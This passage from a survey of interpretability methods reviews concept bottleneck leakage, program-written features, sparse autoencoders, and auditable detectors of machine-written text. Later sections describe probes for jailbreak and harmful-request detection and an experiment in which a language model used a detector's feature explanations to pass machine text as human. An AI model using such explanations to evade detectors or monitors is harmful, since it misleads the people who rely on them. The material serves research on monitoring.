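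### Recent models

Newer designs have closed much of the accuracy gap. Concept embedding models represent each concept with a list of numbers instead of one, and Parisini and colleagues report that they are often as accurate as ordinary networks. But removing up to 90% of the bird concepts leaves their accuracy essentially unchanged, so most of that accuracy can't depend on the named concepts.

Other recent models get their concepts from language models and vision models, so people don't have to annotate images. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) notes in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that models with such concepts still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks, which suggests that the concepts miss something in the images.

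### How 0.7 can identify a species

Suppose two equally common species, A and B, both have red wings, so knowing that a bird has a red wing doesn't help tell them apart. Suppose also that the first part of the model outputs 0.7 for "red wing" on every image of species A and 0.6 on every image of species B. Both values count as "yes", so the concept prediction is always correct. The second part can still identify the species of every bird by using a cutoff of 0.65.

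This is *leakage*, where the predicted value carries information beyond what the concept's name means. Someone inspecting the model would wrongly conclude that a red wing distinguishes A from B.

Leakage also interferes with corrections. If a person confirms that the wing is red and sets the value to 1, that value is above the cutoff, so the model always answers A. Its accuracy falls from 100% to 50%, even though the correction is true.

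### The experiments that exposed leakage

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, trained knee models with only one concept each. Models given the concept's true value had errors between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. The joint models had to predict the concept from the X-ray, which should have put them at a disadvantage, yet their errors were only 0.44 to 0.50. They must have been passing other information about the knee through the concept.

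Margeloiu and colleagues thought sequential models avoided this, since the first part never sees the labels. But in their results, sequential models also beat the true concept in nine of ten cases, by 0.02 to 0.09.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that sequential training leaks. Their task was to say whether a handwritten digit is odd or even, using two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so the true answer to both was always no. A model that used only the true answers would be right 50% of the time, but one that used the predicted probabilities was right 69% of the time. A predicted probability depends on how far an image is from the boundary between yes and no, so it also contains information about the digit's shape. Even randomly generated concepts leaked in this way.

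Missing concepts make leakage worse. In another test, the label was "yes" if at least two of three unrelated concepts were true, but the model had only two of them. Half the time, one of those two is true and the other is false, so the label depends entirely on the third. The best possible AUC from the actual values of the two concepts is therefore 0.875. A jointly trained model reached 0.999, so its two concepts must also have carried information about the third.

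Adding a spare unit for the missing concept did not fix this, because the unit didn't reliably learn that concept and sometimes picked up information about the other two concepts. Forcing the units to be uncorrelated didn't work either. As the ring example showed, two quantities can be uncorrelated and still depend on each other.

Margeloiu and colleagues also used attributions to map which pixels influenced each bird concept. The map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and the maps for "leg color" missed the leg. They caution that the mapping methods may not suit these models, but the species-wide labels could also explain the results. If every bird of a species has the same recorded leg color, a model can recognize the species by its head and output the right color without using the legs. Its "leg color" output would then represent the usual leg color of birds that look like the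 one in the photograph.

### Preventing and measuring leakage

The simplest remedy is to round each predicted concept to yes or no. In the example with two species, both values would become 1 and the hidden difference would disappear. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this on artificial data whose concepts were useless for the task. Accuracy was high with unrounded values and fell to about 50% with rounding, as it should when the concepts are useless. Because rounding discards the model's uncertainty, the paper also repeats each prediction with random parts of the network switched off and combines the rounded results. Rounding isn't a complete solution, because Mahinpei and colleagues found that a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can together capture a surprising amount about an image.

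Parisini and colleagues found several causes of leakage, including a small $\lambda$ and a concept representation that can hold much more than a yes or no. Removing concepts increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons, and making the second part too simple increased it in seven of nine. A linear second part is the easiest to read, but if the label depends on combinations of concepts, training may encode those combinations in the concept values, where nobody can see them.

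They also proposed a score for how much a predicted concept $\hat{c}_i$ reveals about the label $y$ beyond what the true concept $c_i$ reveals:

$$\text{leakage}_i = \max\left(0,\ \frac{I(\hat{c}_i, y) - I(c_i, y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

$H(y)$ is the uncertainty about the label before seeing anything, and $I$ is how much of that uncertainty a concept removes. With two equally common species, $H(y)$ is 1 bit. The true value of "red wing" removes none of it and the predicted value removes all of it, so the score is (1 − 0)/1 = 1, the maximum. A second score measures how much information predicted concepts contain about one another.

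Such a score is useful because the problem may not show up in accuracy at all. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on images of simple 3D shapes, and both predicted every concept and label correctly. When they replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones, one model still predicted every label correctly, but the other's accuracy fell by 67 percentage points. The leakage scores distinguished the two models. The score's correlation with the harm done by corrections was 0.72 on the bird data and 0.49 on images of skin lesions, so it is informative but far from exact.

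Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) proposed another measure in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* and tested it mainly on synthetic data. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) proposes one that compares how well the learned and the true concepts predict the label, starting with the concepts least related to the label. It gives the example of a concept called "young" that encodes a basketball team's name, which helps the model classify the person pictured as male.

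A low leakage score doesn't prove that a model is interpretable. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) scored one training run of each of four designs. An ordinary concept bottleneck model got 0.052, a concept embedding model 0.098, a probabilistic version 0.108 and ECBM only 0.002. ECBM scored so low because it predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts, which means its concepts can't explain the prediction.

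### Is some leakage worth having?

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake, because real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. With only 22 bird concepts, a model without leakage identified 48% of the birds. A model with the same concepts plus 500 unnamed values identified 73%, and predicted the concepts about as well.

When concepts are missing, correcting the named ones has little effect on the predictions of many leaky models. To prevent this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds to the training objective the label error when all the named concepts have their true values. The second part of the model then has to learn to use those values. With this term, correcting concepts improved the leaky model's accuracy.

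Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five largest weights for each species. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same in the leaky model and the strict one, close to the 4.5 shared by two runs of the strict model. This suggests both models use the named concepts in similar ways. But the largest weights don't show how much the smaller ones add up to. If values are on similar scales, five named concepts with weights of 2 can contribute at most 10, while 500 unnamed values with weights of 0.1 can contribute 50. A reader could therefore see which concepts point toward a species without knowing why the leaky model gets another quarter of the photographs right.

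Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful, and that a strict model can't offer a fuller one when concepts are missing. That seems right for birds. Parisini and colleagues are more worried about medicine. They describe a model that recommends cancer treatment using concepts from a biopsy, such as tumor grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't one of the concepts, so the model may encode it in the value for tumor grade. A doctor who corrects the grade would then unknowingly change the information about spread.

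I think where the extra information is stored matters more than how much of it there is. With a separate set of values marked "unnamed", the doctor can at least see that something is missing, while a number labelled "tumor grade" that also encodes spread is misleading. Training can still mix named and unnamed information, as the experiment with the spare unit showed.

### Features written as programs

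A concept in a bottleneck model has a readable name, but a neural network still computes its value. In *Programmatic Representation Learning with Language Models*, Poesia and Sampaio (2025) replace that network with short programs. A language model writes Python functions, each with a one-line description, that turn an image, a text or a chess position into a single number. Decision trees then make predictions from those numbers. They call the result a LeaPR model.

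They search for useful functions in two ways. In the first, called F2, the language model writes ten functions at a time. The system trains a random forest on all the functions so far, scores each one's contribution, and shows the language model a selection with their scores before asking for ten more. The system rescores every function each round so that early ones don't keep an advantage just because they came first.

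The second method, D-ID3, grows a single decision tree. It finds the branch with the most errors, tells the language model which tests lead there, and asks for functions that would separate the remaining cases. The functions therefore become more specialized as the tree grows. Both methods then train a new forest of 500 trees on the collected functions to make the final predictions.

The table compares D-ID3's better results with those of neural networks and of forests that use the raw input. F1 is a score out of 100 that combines the share of machine-written texts a detector finds with the share of its flags that are correct.

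| Task | Program features | Best neural model | Forest on raw input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, accuracy | 96.9% | 98.8% | 95.6% |
| Clothing images, accuracy | 88.5% | 90.9% | 88.3% |
| Detecting machine-written text, F1 | 98.8 | 99.0 | – |
| Chess, best move chosen | 33.5% | 58.5% | 14.5% |

On the two image tasks, the programs add little to what a forest can do with raw pixels. They help much more in chess, where LeaPR trained on only 200,000 positions. The neural network in the table trained on 500 million positions, and when trained on 50 million, it chose the best move 30.3% of the time.

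Some of the functions are clever. One tells an 8 from a 5 by counting the loose ends of the pen strokes, since closed loops have few. The language model that wrote it was given the names of the digits to separate but no images.

However, a LeaPR model can have up to 1,000 features, and one chess model used up to 50,000 lines of code. Although each function is readable, there are too many to read in full, so Poesia and Sampaio used SHAP to decide which ones to look at.

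### Curly quotation marks and green pixels

In the detector of machine-written text, two of the three most important features were about quotation marks. One measured the fraction that were curly rather than straight. Texts by people nearly always used one kind, so they scored 0 or 1, while machine-written texts often mixed the two. The remaining feature of the three was the share of text inside parentheses, and almost every text with more than 10% was written by a person.

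Poesia and Sampaio suggest that people's quotation marks may reflect the settings on their devices. If so, the detector has partly learned how the texts were typed or prepared, and a program that standardizes quotation marks could defeat it. A readable feature revealed this quickly, but testing on more texts from the same collection wouldn't have, just as more records from the same years wouldn't have exposed the employment contracts at IBM.

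The second case uses a dataset of land birds and water birds in which the background is a misleading clue. A LeaPR model correctly classified every land bird pictured on land, but only 84% of those pictured on water. Poesia and Sampaio looked at the first land bird that the model mistook for a water bird. The three features with the largest attributions measured how colorful the center of the image was, its ratio of blue to green, and its share of clearly green pixels. The descriptions of the last two mention vegetation, so the model seems to have relied on the background. The language model had also written features about the bird itself, such as the share of reddish pixels in the center, but the LeaPR model's decision trees did not use some of them.

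The drop from 100% to 84% is strong evidence that the background matters. The attributions are weaker evidence of how it matters, because they come from one photograph, and a green pixel in the center could belong to a leaf or to the bird. To test the explanation, one could remove the vegetation features, retrain the model and see whether the drop disappears.

### When the description doesn't match the code

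A function's description is only the language model's account of what the code does. The description of the quotation-mark function includes the claim that curly marks indicate published or edited text. The code counts the marks correctly, but that claim doesn't fit the data, since many texts written by people had no curly marks.

In other cases the code itself computes something else. These are all among the functions that Poesia and Sampaio print:

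| Description | What the code measures | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Proportion of first-person pronouns | "me", "my", "we" and others, but never "I" | "I think I like my dog" scores 1/6 instead of 3/6 |
| Proportion of text in the passive voice | Words like "is" or "was" followed by any word | "She was happy" counts as passive |
| Proportion of bright spots | Pixels brighter than 90% of the same image | About 10% for most images, but 0 if a fifth of the image is pure white |
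| Attackers near each king | Pieces attacking the king's own square | Always 0 unless a king is in check |

The first mistake happens because the code converts the text to lower case and then looks for a capital "I". The second affects one of the printed trees for detecting machine-written text, which tests for the "passive voice" twice in a row. Someone reading that tree could draw a false conclusion about how machines write.

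A mislabeled feature can still predict well, so accuracy won't expose these errors. But mislabeling is much easier to find than leakage. Anyone who knows Python can spot the missing "I" in a minute or catch it with one test sentence, whereas nobody can look up how a network computes "red wing". Poesia and Sampaio used two small models, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 mini, and stronger ones would probably make fewer mistakes. Testing each important function on a few simple cases before trusting its name would still be sensible.

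### How much of an embedding can named features recover?

Researchers can keep a learned representation and measure how much of it named features account for. *Embedding-Aware Feature Discovery* (Sakhno, Sergeev and colleagues, 2026) does this for bank customers. A neural network turns each customer's transactions into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that summarizes them. A language model then writes features such as the number of purchases in the last 30 days, and the system scores each feature on how well it matches the embedding and how useful it is for prediction.

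The match is an $R^2$, the share of variance that a prediction explains, and its value depends on which side predicts the other. Suppose an embedding has two unrelated coordinates with equal variance. The first is exactly the number of purchases, and the second is something nobody has named. The embedding predicts the number of purchases perfectly, with an $R^2$ of 1. But the number of purchases predicts only one of the two coordinates, so it explains half of the embedding's variance.

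Sakhno and colleagues define their score in the second direction, from features to embedding, but the results they report run in the first. For an embedding called CoLES, they give these values for 43 features in four groups:

| Feature group | $R^2$ from the embedding |
|---|---|
| Activity | 0.90 |
| Spending categories | 0.82 |
| Amounts | 0.45 |
| Timing | 0.33 |

The 0.90 means that the embedding contains most of the information in the activity features, not that those features explain 90% of the embedding.

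The low value for timing suggests that the network captured little about it, though the information might also be there in a form that the small prediction model couldn't extract. Sakhno and colleagues changed how the network receives times and amounts, and the $R^2$ for timing rose to 0.61. The AUC for predicting which customers would leave the bank also rose slightly, from 0.835 to 0.845, but the $R^2$ for spending categories fell to 0.69. Keeping the original embedding and adding the written features as extra inputs worked better, with an AUC of 0.872.

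An auditor would care more about the opposite gap, the part of the embedding that no named feature explains. It could be noise, a useful pattern that nobody has thought of, or something sensitive. For example, none of the four groups is about gender, but a classifier using CoLES embeddings predicted customers' gender with an AUC of 0.89 on another set of bank records. To see how much a prediction depends on the unexplained part, one could compare a model trained on the named features alone with one trained on the features plus the embedding.

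Sakhno and colleagues also show how to reduce specific information in an embedding by penalizing any statistical link between the two during training. For spending categories, this lowered the $R^2$ by about 18 percentage points, while the AUC for predicting which customers would leave fell by only 1% to 2%. But the method works only for information that someone has thought to name, and a different model might still recover some of what the first one could not.

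## Language models: sparse features in place of dense activations

A sparse autoencoder splits a network's activations into many separate features, which people or language models name afterwards. Unlike the methods in the previous section, it doesn't need anyone to name concepts in advance.

A language model turns each word or word fragment (a *token*) into a list of numbers called activations, often thousands of them. A single activation is hard to interpret because it usually responds to several unrelated things. The common explanation is that the network has more concepts to represent than activations, so it represents each concept as a particular combination of activations, called a direction, and the directions overlap. Principal components don't reliably separate these directions, since the largest components can miss much of what a network computes, as the section on genetic ancestry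 showed.

### Three concepts in two activations

Suppose a tiny network has two activations and three concepts. It represents cats by the direction (1, 0), France by (0, 1) and music by (0.6, 0.8). A text about cats gives the activations (2, 0), and a text about music gives (1.2, 1.6). The first activation is positive for both, so nobody can tell from it alone whether the text is about cats.

A sparse autoencoder has two parts. The encoder turns the activations $x$ into features $z$, and the decoder tries to rebuild the activations from those features:

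$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. There are usually many more features than activations, and training adjusts the weights $W$ and constants $b$ to minimize

$$\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

The first term penalizes errors in the rebuilt activations, and the second penalizes using features. Many recent versions drop the second term and keep only the $k$ largest features for each input.

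In the example, the encoder and decoder both use the three directions, all constants are zero, and $k = 1$. For the text about music, the encoder computes 1.2 for cats, 1.6 for France and 0.6 × 1.2 + 0.8 × 1.6 = 2.0 for music. It keeps only the 2.0, and the decoder returns 2.0 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6), which is the original activation. For the text about cats, the three values are 2, 0 and 1.2, so the encoder keeps only the cat feature.

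The penalty also favors using music alone. Combining 1.2 units of cats with 1.6 units of France also rebuilds (1.2, 1.6), but those amounts add up to 2.8, compared to 2.0 for music. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the losses are 0.28 and 0.20.

However, a text that is about cats and France, in those amounts, has the same activations, and the autoencoder would wrongly detect music. A real network has many more dimensions, so its directions can overlap less, but the method still relies on each text involving only a few of the possible concepts. In practice, the autoencoder also has to learn the directions during training.

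### Naming the features

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe the usual way to label a sparse autoencoder's features. A language model reads some texts that strongly activate a feature and some that don't, and writes down what the first group has in common. To check the label, a language model uses it to predict which other texts activate the feature. The label's score measures how closely the predictions match the real activations.

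Allowing more features per text preserves more information but makes each feature harder to interpret. Park, Kim and Ko (2025) showed this in *Decoding Dense Embeddings*, using a search model that turns passages into embeddings. They asked a language model to pick out the one passage in ten that didn't activate a given feature. It was right 86% of the time with an average of 32 active features per passage, and 76% of the time with 128. Searching with embeddings rebuilt from the features kept 80% of the original search quality with 32 active features and 90% with 128.

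People could use the labels too. Given the labels of a passage's active features, they picked the right passage out of ten in 94% of 600 trials. The nine wrong passages were random, though, so a rough idea of the topic was probably enough. People also correctly predicted which of two passages the search model would rank higher in 90% to 94% of cases. But they saw the passages as well as the labels, and Park and colleagues don't report how well people did without the labels.

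### Probes on 113 datasets

If a concept corresponds to one or a few sparse features, a probe that uses only those features should need less data and be less likely to learn accidental patterns. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a sentence is grammatical.

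For each task, they ran the texts through the language model Gemma 2 9B and collected its activations at the last token. The sparse probes were logistic regressions on the 16 or 128 features whose averages differed most between the two classes. The dense probes used the activations themselves, with a method chosen from five, from logistic regression to a small neural network.

Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether an engineer who picks the best probe on separate validation data would get better test results if sparse probes were among the options. They did this because comparing the best sparse probe with the best dense probe on the test data would favor whichever kind had more attempts. Where the validation data would have been misleading, they compared one sparse probe directly with logistic regression.

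| Condition | What they changed | Effect of using sparse probes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Nothing, with up to 1,024 training examples | Chosen for 14 of 113 tasks, slight loss on average |
| Little data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average gain |
| Unbalanced classes | 5% to 95% positive examples | No average gain |
| Wrong labels | Up to half the training labels flipped | No average gain |
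| Different test texts | Translations, altered names and harder versions, for 8 tasks | Often worse than logistic regression |

The last row is the most surprising, because a probe on the right concept should still work when the texts change. In one task, a single feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 on French translations. The feature did not respond to the French phrase at all, although its label, "mentions of living rooms", is not limited to English.

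Researchers at Anthropic had earlier found a slight advantage for sparse probes on one dataset, using each feature's highest value in the text instead of its value at the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same, sparse probes went from winning on 2.2% of datasets to winning on 19.6%. That share fell to 8.7% once they gave the dense probes a better way to combine tokens. Their blog post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, describes this as a recurring pattern in which promising results disappeared after they found a strong baseline. They had wanted sparse autoencoders to win, which makes the negative result more convincing.

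### Detecting harmful requests

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar result on detecting whether a user is asking for something harmful. They trained probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 prompts from different sources. Some of the harmful prompts contained jailbreaks, which are wordings meant to trick a model into complying, and the test set used jailbreaks that were not in the training set. Other prompts looked harmful but weren't, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

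An ordinary linear probe had an AUC above 0.999 on the new prompts. No single sparse feature could fit the training data. Probes with about 20 features fitted it and did well on similar prompts, but clearly worse on the new ones. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

Part of the reason is that the autoencoder loses information. A linear probe trained on the rebuilt activations did almost as well as the original probe on familiar prompts, but its AUC was 0.048 lower on the new ones. Smith and colleagues suggest other possible causes, though the experiment can't distinguish between them. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or the autoencoder may have learned the relevant concepts badly. The autoencoder may also represent misleading patterns as cleanly as useful ones, in which case using few features gives no protection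 against them.

Sparse features did help the team find a flaw in the data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks, which worked because only the harmless set contained questions. The team fixed this and other formatting differences before the final comparison, and the fixes probably helped the dense probes too. The comparison therefore somewhat understates what the sparse features contributed. The team still decided to give sparse autoencoder research a lower priority.

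### Searching for concepts nobody specified

The results are better when researchers don't know in advance which concept they are looking for. Movva and colleagues (2025) wanted to know what makes people click on a news headline. As Peng and colleagues recount, Movva's team trained a sparse autoencoder on embeddings of the headlines, selected the features that best predicted clicks, and labelled only those. Each label became a hypothesis, for example that headlines mentioning surprise get more clicks. The method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than asking a language model directly or using older methods based on words and topics, and people rated its hypotheses as more helpful.

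In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) used the same idea to compare collections of text. They ran every text through one language model, Llama 3.3 70B, and recorded which of about 61,000 labelled features were active. Features that are much more common in one collection than in another suggest how the two differ. The texts can come from any source, since the language model only processes them.

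They compared the answers of xAI's Grok-4 to 1,000 prompts with those of nine other models. Grok-4 was 20 percentage points more likely to point out ambiguities and 46 points more likely to invite further conversation. In this and similar comparisons, the differences they found were larger on average than those found by having a language model read the answers directly, a method that also cost two to eight times as much. A separate language model checked every answer for each proposed difference, so these figures don't depend on the features' labels being right.

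In another test, the researchers hid ten texts with unusual combinations, such as Croatian full of emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. The sparse features revealed the combinations. A language model that read all the texts found the combinations only some of the time, depending on the order of the texts. The researchers also searched the training data of a model called Tulu-3 and found that math problems in a certain format trigger the phrase "I hope it is correct".

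### Known and unknown concepts

Peng and colleagues think these results are consistent. Sparse features lost on tasks where someone had already specified the concept, such as basketball players or harmful intent, and won on tasks where the goal was to find the concept. The concept to be found can be a familiar one, since a researcher who knows what surprise is may not know that it predicts clicks.

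A sparse autoencoder's features can't contain more information about a text than the activations they come from, so a dense probe with enough training data has the advantage at detection. But training a dense probe requires knowing what to look for, while a sparse autoencoder provides a long list of candidates.

A feature's mistakes also matter less in a search for hypotheses than in detection. Suppose a feature labelled "surprise" is active for only half of the surprising headlines. It can still lead a researcher to consider surprise, and the researcher can then have people or a language model mark every headline for surprise and test the hypothesis without the feature.

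The five people who wrote this argument also developed the main method, so they have a stake in its success. But the evidence from Jiang and colleagues supports the same conclusion, and Jiang's coauthors include Lewis Smith and Neel Nanda, who had both worked on the negative results at DeepMind.

The division is not strict, though. Kantamneni and colleagues also used sparse features for discovery. In a dataset of human and machine-written text, a feature that mostly responds to punctuation separated the two with an AUC of 0.82. The machine-written texts tended to end in a period and the human ones in a space. But when they ran an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text, it also responded most strongly to punctuation, so it would have exposed the same flaw in the dataset. They still think sparse features may have an advantage, since an autoencoder can separate several patterns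 that an ordinary probe mixes into one.

A search is also limited to the features in the list. About 4,000 of the 65,536 features in the autoencoder that Jiang and colleagues used had no label. They think this may be because Goodfire, the company that trained it, had removed many harmful features. Someone using this autoencoder to look for harmful behavior could miss it.

I think the distinction is useful as advice about which tool to try first. It doesn't help much with safety monitoring, where people often know what they want to detect. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers consider such problems the most important.

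### When a feature misses what its label describes

Researchers usually label a feature from texts that activate it. These texts show what the feature responds to but not what it misses, as the French living rooms illustrate. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested how often features miss texts similar to those that activate them. They showed a language model 15 snippets that activated a feature and asked for ten new texts like them. The feature's *sensitivity* is the share of the new texts that activate it. They left the feature's label out of the request, so a bad label couldn't lower the score.

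They examined an autoencoder with about a million features, trained on the language model Gemma 2 2B. Of the 1,347 tested features whose labels scored at least 0.9, 82 responded to half or fewer of the new texts, including 23 that responded to a fifth or fewer. A high label score therefore doesn't guarantee that a feature will respond to most of the new texts, though about 94% of these features did.

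The failures usually came from the features rather than from new texts that were too different from the original examples. People compared texts with a feature's original examples without knowing where the texts came from. They judged 79% of the texts that had failed to activate the feature to be indistinguishable from the examples, compared to 83% of the texts that did activate it. The true share of unreliable features could be higher or lower, because Tian and colleagues had to exclude 79% of the features they sampled. Some were too rare to test, and others didn't activate even on shortened versions of their own examples.

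Labels can also be plainly wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that picked out Italian places with an AUC of 0.989 but had the label "names of researchers and scientific authors".

In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026), five PhD students had half an hour to explore a news classifier through its sparse features. They liked being able to rank features by how often the classifier made mistakes when each feature was active. But some features made no sense to them, and others didn't respond to test sentences as they expected. Even a snippet copied from the tool's examples might not activate the feature, because activations also depend on the surrounding text, which the tool didn't show. The students worked in interpretability research, so other users would probably have more trouble.

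### Features that change with the size of the dictionary

The full set of features is called a *dictionary*, and researchers have to choose its size. If each size gave completely different features, it would be hard to claim that any of them were the concepts the network uses.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, assume that such concepts exist. In their theory, every activation vector is a sum of a few "atomic" directions out of a very large number:

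$$f(x) = z_1(x)\,a_1 + z_2(x)\,a_2 + \dots + z_M(x)\,a_M$$

Here $a_i$ is the direction of concept $i$ and $z_i(x)$ is how strongly text $x$ involves it. At most $K$ of the $z_i(x)$ are above zero for any text. The paper proves that if the texts are varied enough, no other dictionary can describe all the activations exactly with fewer features per text. A smaller dictionary can describe them exactly only by using at least twice as many features for some texts. The paper also proves that dictionaries too small to hold every concept still recover the most common ones, and that larger dictionaries recover more of them.

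A made-up example shows why features might seem to disappear and return as a dictionary grows. Suppose a network has separate directions for pets, dogs and cats. A dictionary with room for only one feature will learn roughly "pet". With room for two, it does best with "pet and dog" and "pet and cat", so no feature responds to all pets. With room for three, it can learn "pet", "dog" and "cat" separately, so it again has a feature for all pets.

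Peng and colleagues found this pattern in embeddings from a Google model. They looked for the feature that best matched texts with the prefix "a", and checked how often it activated on particular longer prefixes.

| Dictionary size | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the middle row, a reader who trusted the label "starts with a" would be wrong about most of these texts, because separate features for "ab", "ap" and "as" were active instead. The dip disappeared when the smaller dictionaries could use as many features per text as the largest ones, so a tight limit on active features may be the main cause.

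The theory also predicts that many features will reappear in dictionaries of different sizes. In two embedding models, about 70% of the directions in dictionaries of 4,096 features had a close match in every larger dictionary. Fewer directions, between 26% and 59%, had a match in a dictionary trained on different texts. For principal components, that share was usually about 1% and at most 15%.

This is encouraging evidence that many features reflect something in the network. But a "close match" means a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, so matching features can be about 45 degrees apart and may not respond to exactly the same texts. Many features also have no match, so an auditor who trained a second autoencoder on other data could fail to find about half of the features from the first audit.

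Tian and colleagues found that features became less sensitive on average as dictionaries grew, which seems to conflict with the theory. Their finding may still be compatible with that of Peng and colleagues, who followed a few known families of concepts. Tian and colleagues averaged over all the features they could test, including the narrow ones that only large dictionaries contain. They also found slightly higher sensitivity when more features could be active at once, as the theory suggests.

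### A detector of machine-written text

In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) use labelled features in a working classifier. Universities and conferences use detectors to decide whether a person or a language model wrote a text. The most accurate detectors are neural networks that provide no explanation for their results, which is a serious problem for someone accused of cheating.

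Their system runs a text through Gemma 2 2B, applies sparse autoencoders at four layers, and records each feature's highest value in the text. A language model writes a label of at most 20 words for every feature, then uses the label to predict how strongly the feature responds to 50 documents. The system discards features whose predicted and actual levels have a rank correlation below 0.7. A logistic regression with a lasso-style penalty makes the final decision from the remaining features, so each one has a label and a fixed weight.

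Dugan and colleagues trained the detectors on 610,000 documents, including machine-written texts from 41 language models. The table shows the share of machine-written texts each detector caught when it was set to wrongly flag 5% of human texts. The last two columns use texts from outside the training data.

| Detector | Similar texts | New texts (COLING) | New texts (RAID) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made style features | 36% | 34% | 44% |
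| Gemma, retrained as a detector | 99% | 53% | 75% |
| Labelled features of the retrained Gemma | 97% | 49% | 65% |
| Labelled features of the original Gemma | 76% | 61% | 79% |
| The same, with autoencoders adapted to these texts | 81% | 89% | 84% |

On similar texts, the labelled features of the retrained network are almost as accurate as the network itself. On new texts, the last row has clearly the best result. This looks like an exception to the rule about known concepts, since someone specified the concept "written by a machine" in advance.

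But the comparison lacks a dense probe on the *original* Gemma's activations. Retraining may have made the network rely on quirks of the training texts, so a dense probe on the original network might also do well on new texts. The third row supports this explanation, because sparse features of the retrained network also do badly on new texts. The results show that a detector can be accurate using labelled features, but not that sparsity made it more accurate.

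Removing the poorly labelled features reduced the share of COLING texts that the original Gemma's features caught from 82% to 61%. It made almost no difference for the adapted version.

### What an auditor can see

Dugan and colleagues also trained detectors on reviews of scientific papers, some by people and some by language models. Every trained detector was nearly perfect, including the one with hand-made style features, which suggested that the task was too easy. The labelled features show why. These are some of the most important ones, with their average effect on the log-odds that a machine wrote the review:

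| Label (shortened) | Effect | Human reviews | Machine reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word "thorough" | +0.99 | 9,606 | 79,708 |
| Double colons after bold section headers | +0.67 | 11 | 54,293 |
| Opening square bracket in a list | +0.61 | 7 | 22,541 |
| "I" at the start of a sentence or after punctuation | −0.92 | 78,205 | 10,209 |
| "Seem" or "seems" in an opinion | −0.81 | 59,993 | 1,133 |
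| Closing parenthesis followed by a period | −0.75 | 45,779 | 30 |

The double colons nearly double the odds that a machine wrote the review. Like the curly quotation marks in the earlier detector, they may only reflect how someone prepared the texts. An auditor can see this at once and drop the feature. A reviewer flagged because of the "thorough" feature could point out that thousands of human reviews also activate it.

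It is harder to decide whether such a feature is legitimate. Dugan and colleagues argue that a formatting habit is fair evidence if a model shows it everywhere, but they leave the decision to the auditor. The table isn't enough to decide this, because all its counts come from one collection of reviews.

The last row is odd because it seems unlikely that language models almost never end a sentence with a parenthesis. The files may have differed, or the feature may respond to something narrower than its label describes. Dugan and colleagues warn about the second possibility. If a feature responds to "Tom" only after "Hello", and every "Tom" in the data follows "Hello", the label "the word Tom" will get a perfect score despite being too broad. In an informal check with search patterns written from the labels, about half of the features matched their labels almost exactly, and the other labels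 were too broad to varying degrees.

They also tested whether the labels describe what the detector responds to. They had a language model rewrite texts to remove one labelled feature at a time, then compared the change in the detector's score with the feature's calculated importance. For the paper reviews, the rank correlation was between 0.69 and 0.81, and the score moved in the expected direction for 89% to 99% of features. For general texts, the correlation was only 0.36 to 0.62, so the explanations are less reliable there.

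In a second test, a language model tried to make machine-written texts pass as human. When it was given only that instruction, it fooled the detectors at most 8.7% of the time. When it also got the list of active features, and a fresh list after each of its first two attempts, it succeeded 60% to 100% of the time. This is good evidence that the lists contain most of what matters to the detector. But anyone who can see the explanations can also use them to avoid detection, so a university might want to show them to an accused student but not to the public.

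### Rules over named inputs

Sparse autoencoders can also be used on tables of named inputs, where a feature's label can be an exact rule. *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks for Tabular Data* (Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025) introduces one such network, XNNTab. An ordinary neural network first turns the inputs into 32 activations, and a sparse autoencoder rewrites these as 64 features. The prediction is a weighted sum of the features.

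A rule-learning program labels a feature by looking for a simple rule that picks out people whose records strongly activate it. In census data used to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year, one label is "not married, education code below 13, and capital gain of at most $8,028". Anyone can check this rule against a person's record without using a language model or judging what a text means.

| Model | Income, accuracy | Bank customers leaving, accuracy |
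|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 81.5% | 80.8% |
| Decision tree | 85.1% | 84.9% |
| XNNTab | 85.0% | 86.1% |
| Ordinary neural network | 85.0% | 86.0% |
| Boosted trees | 86.9% | 86.1% |

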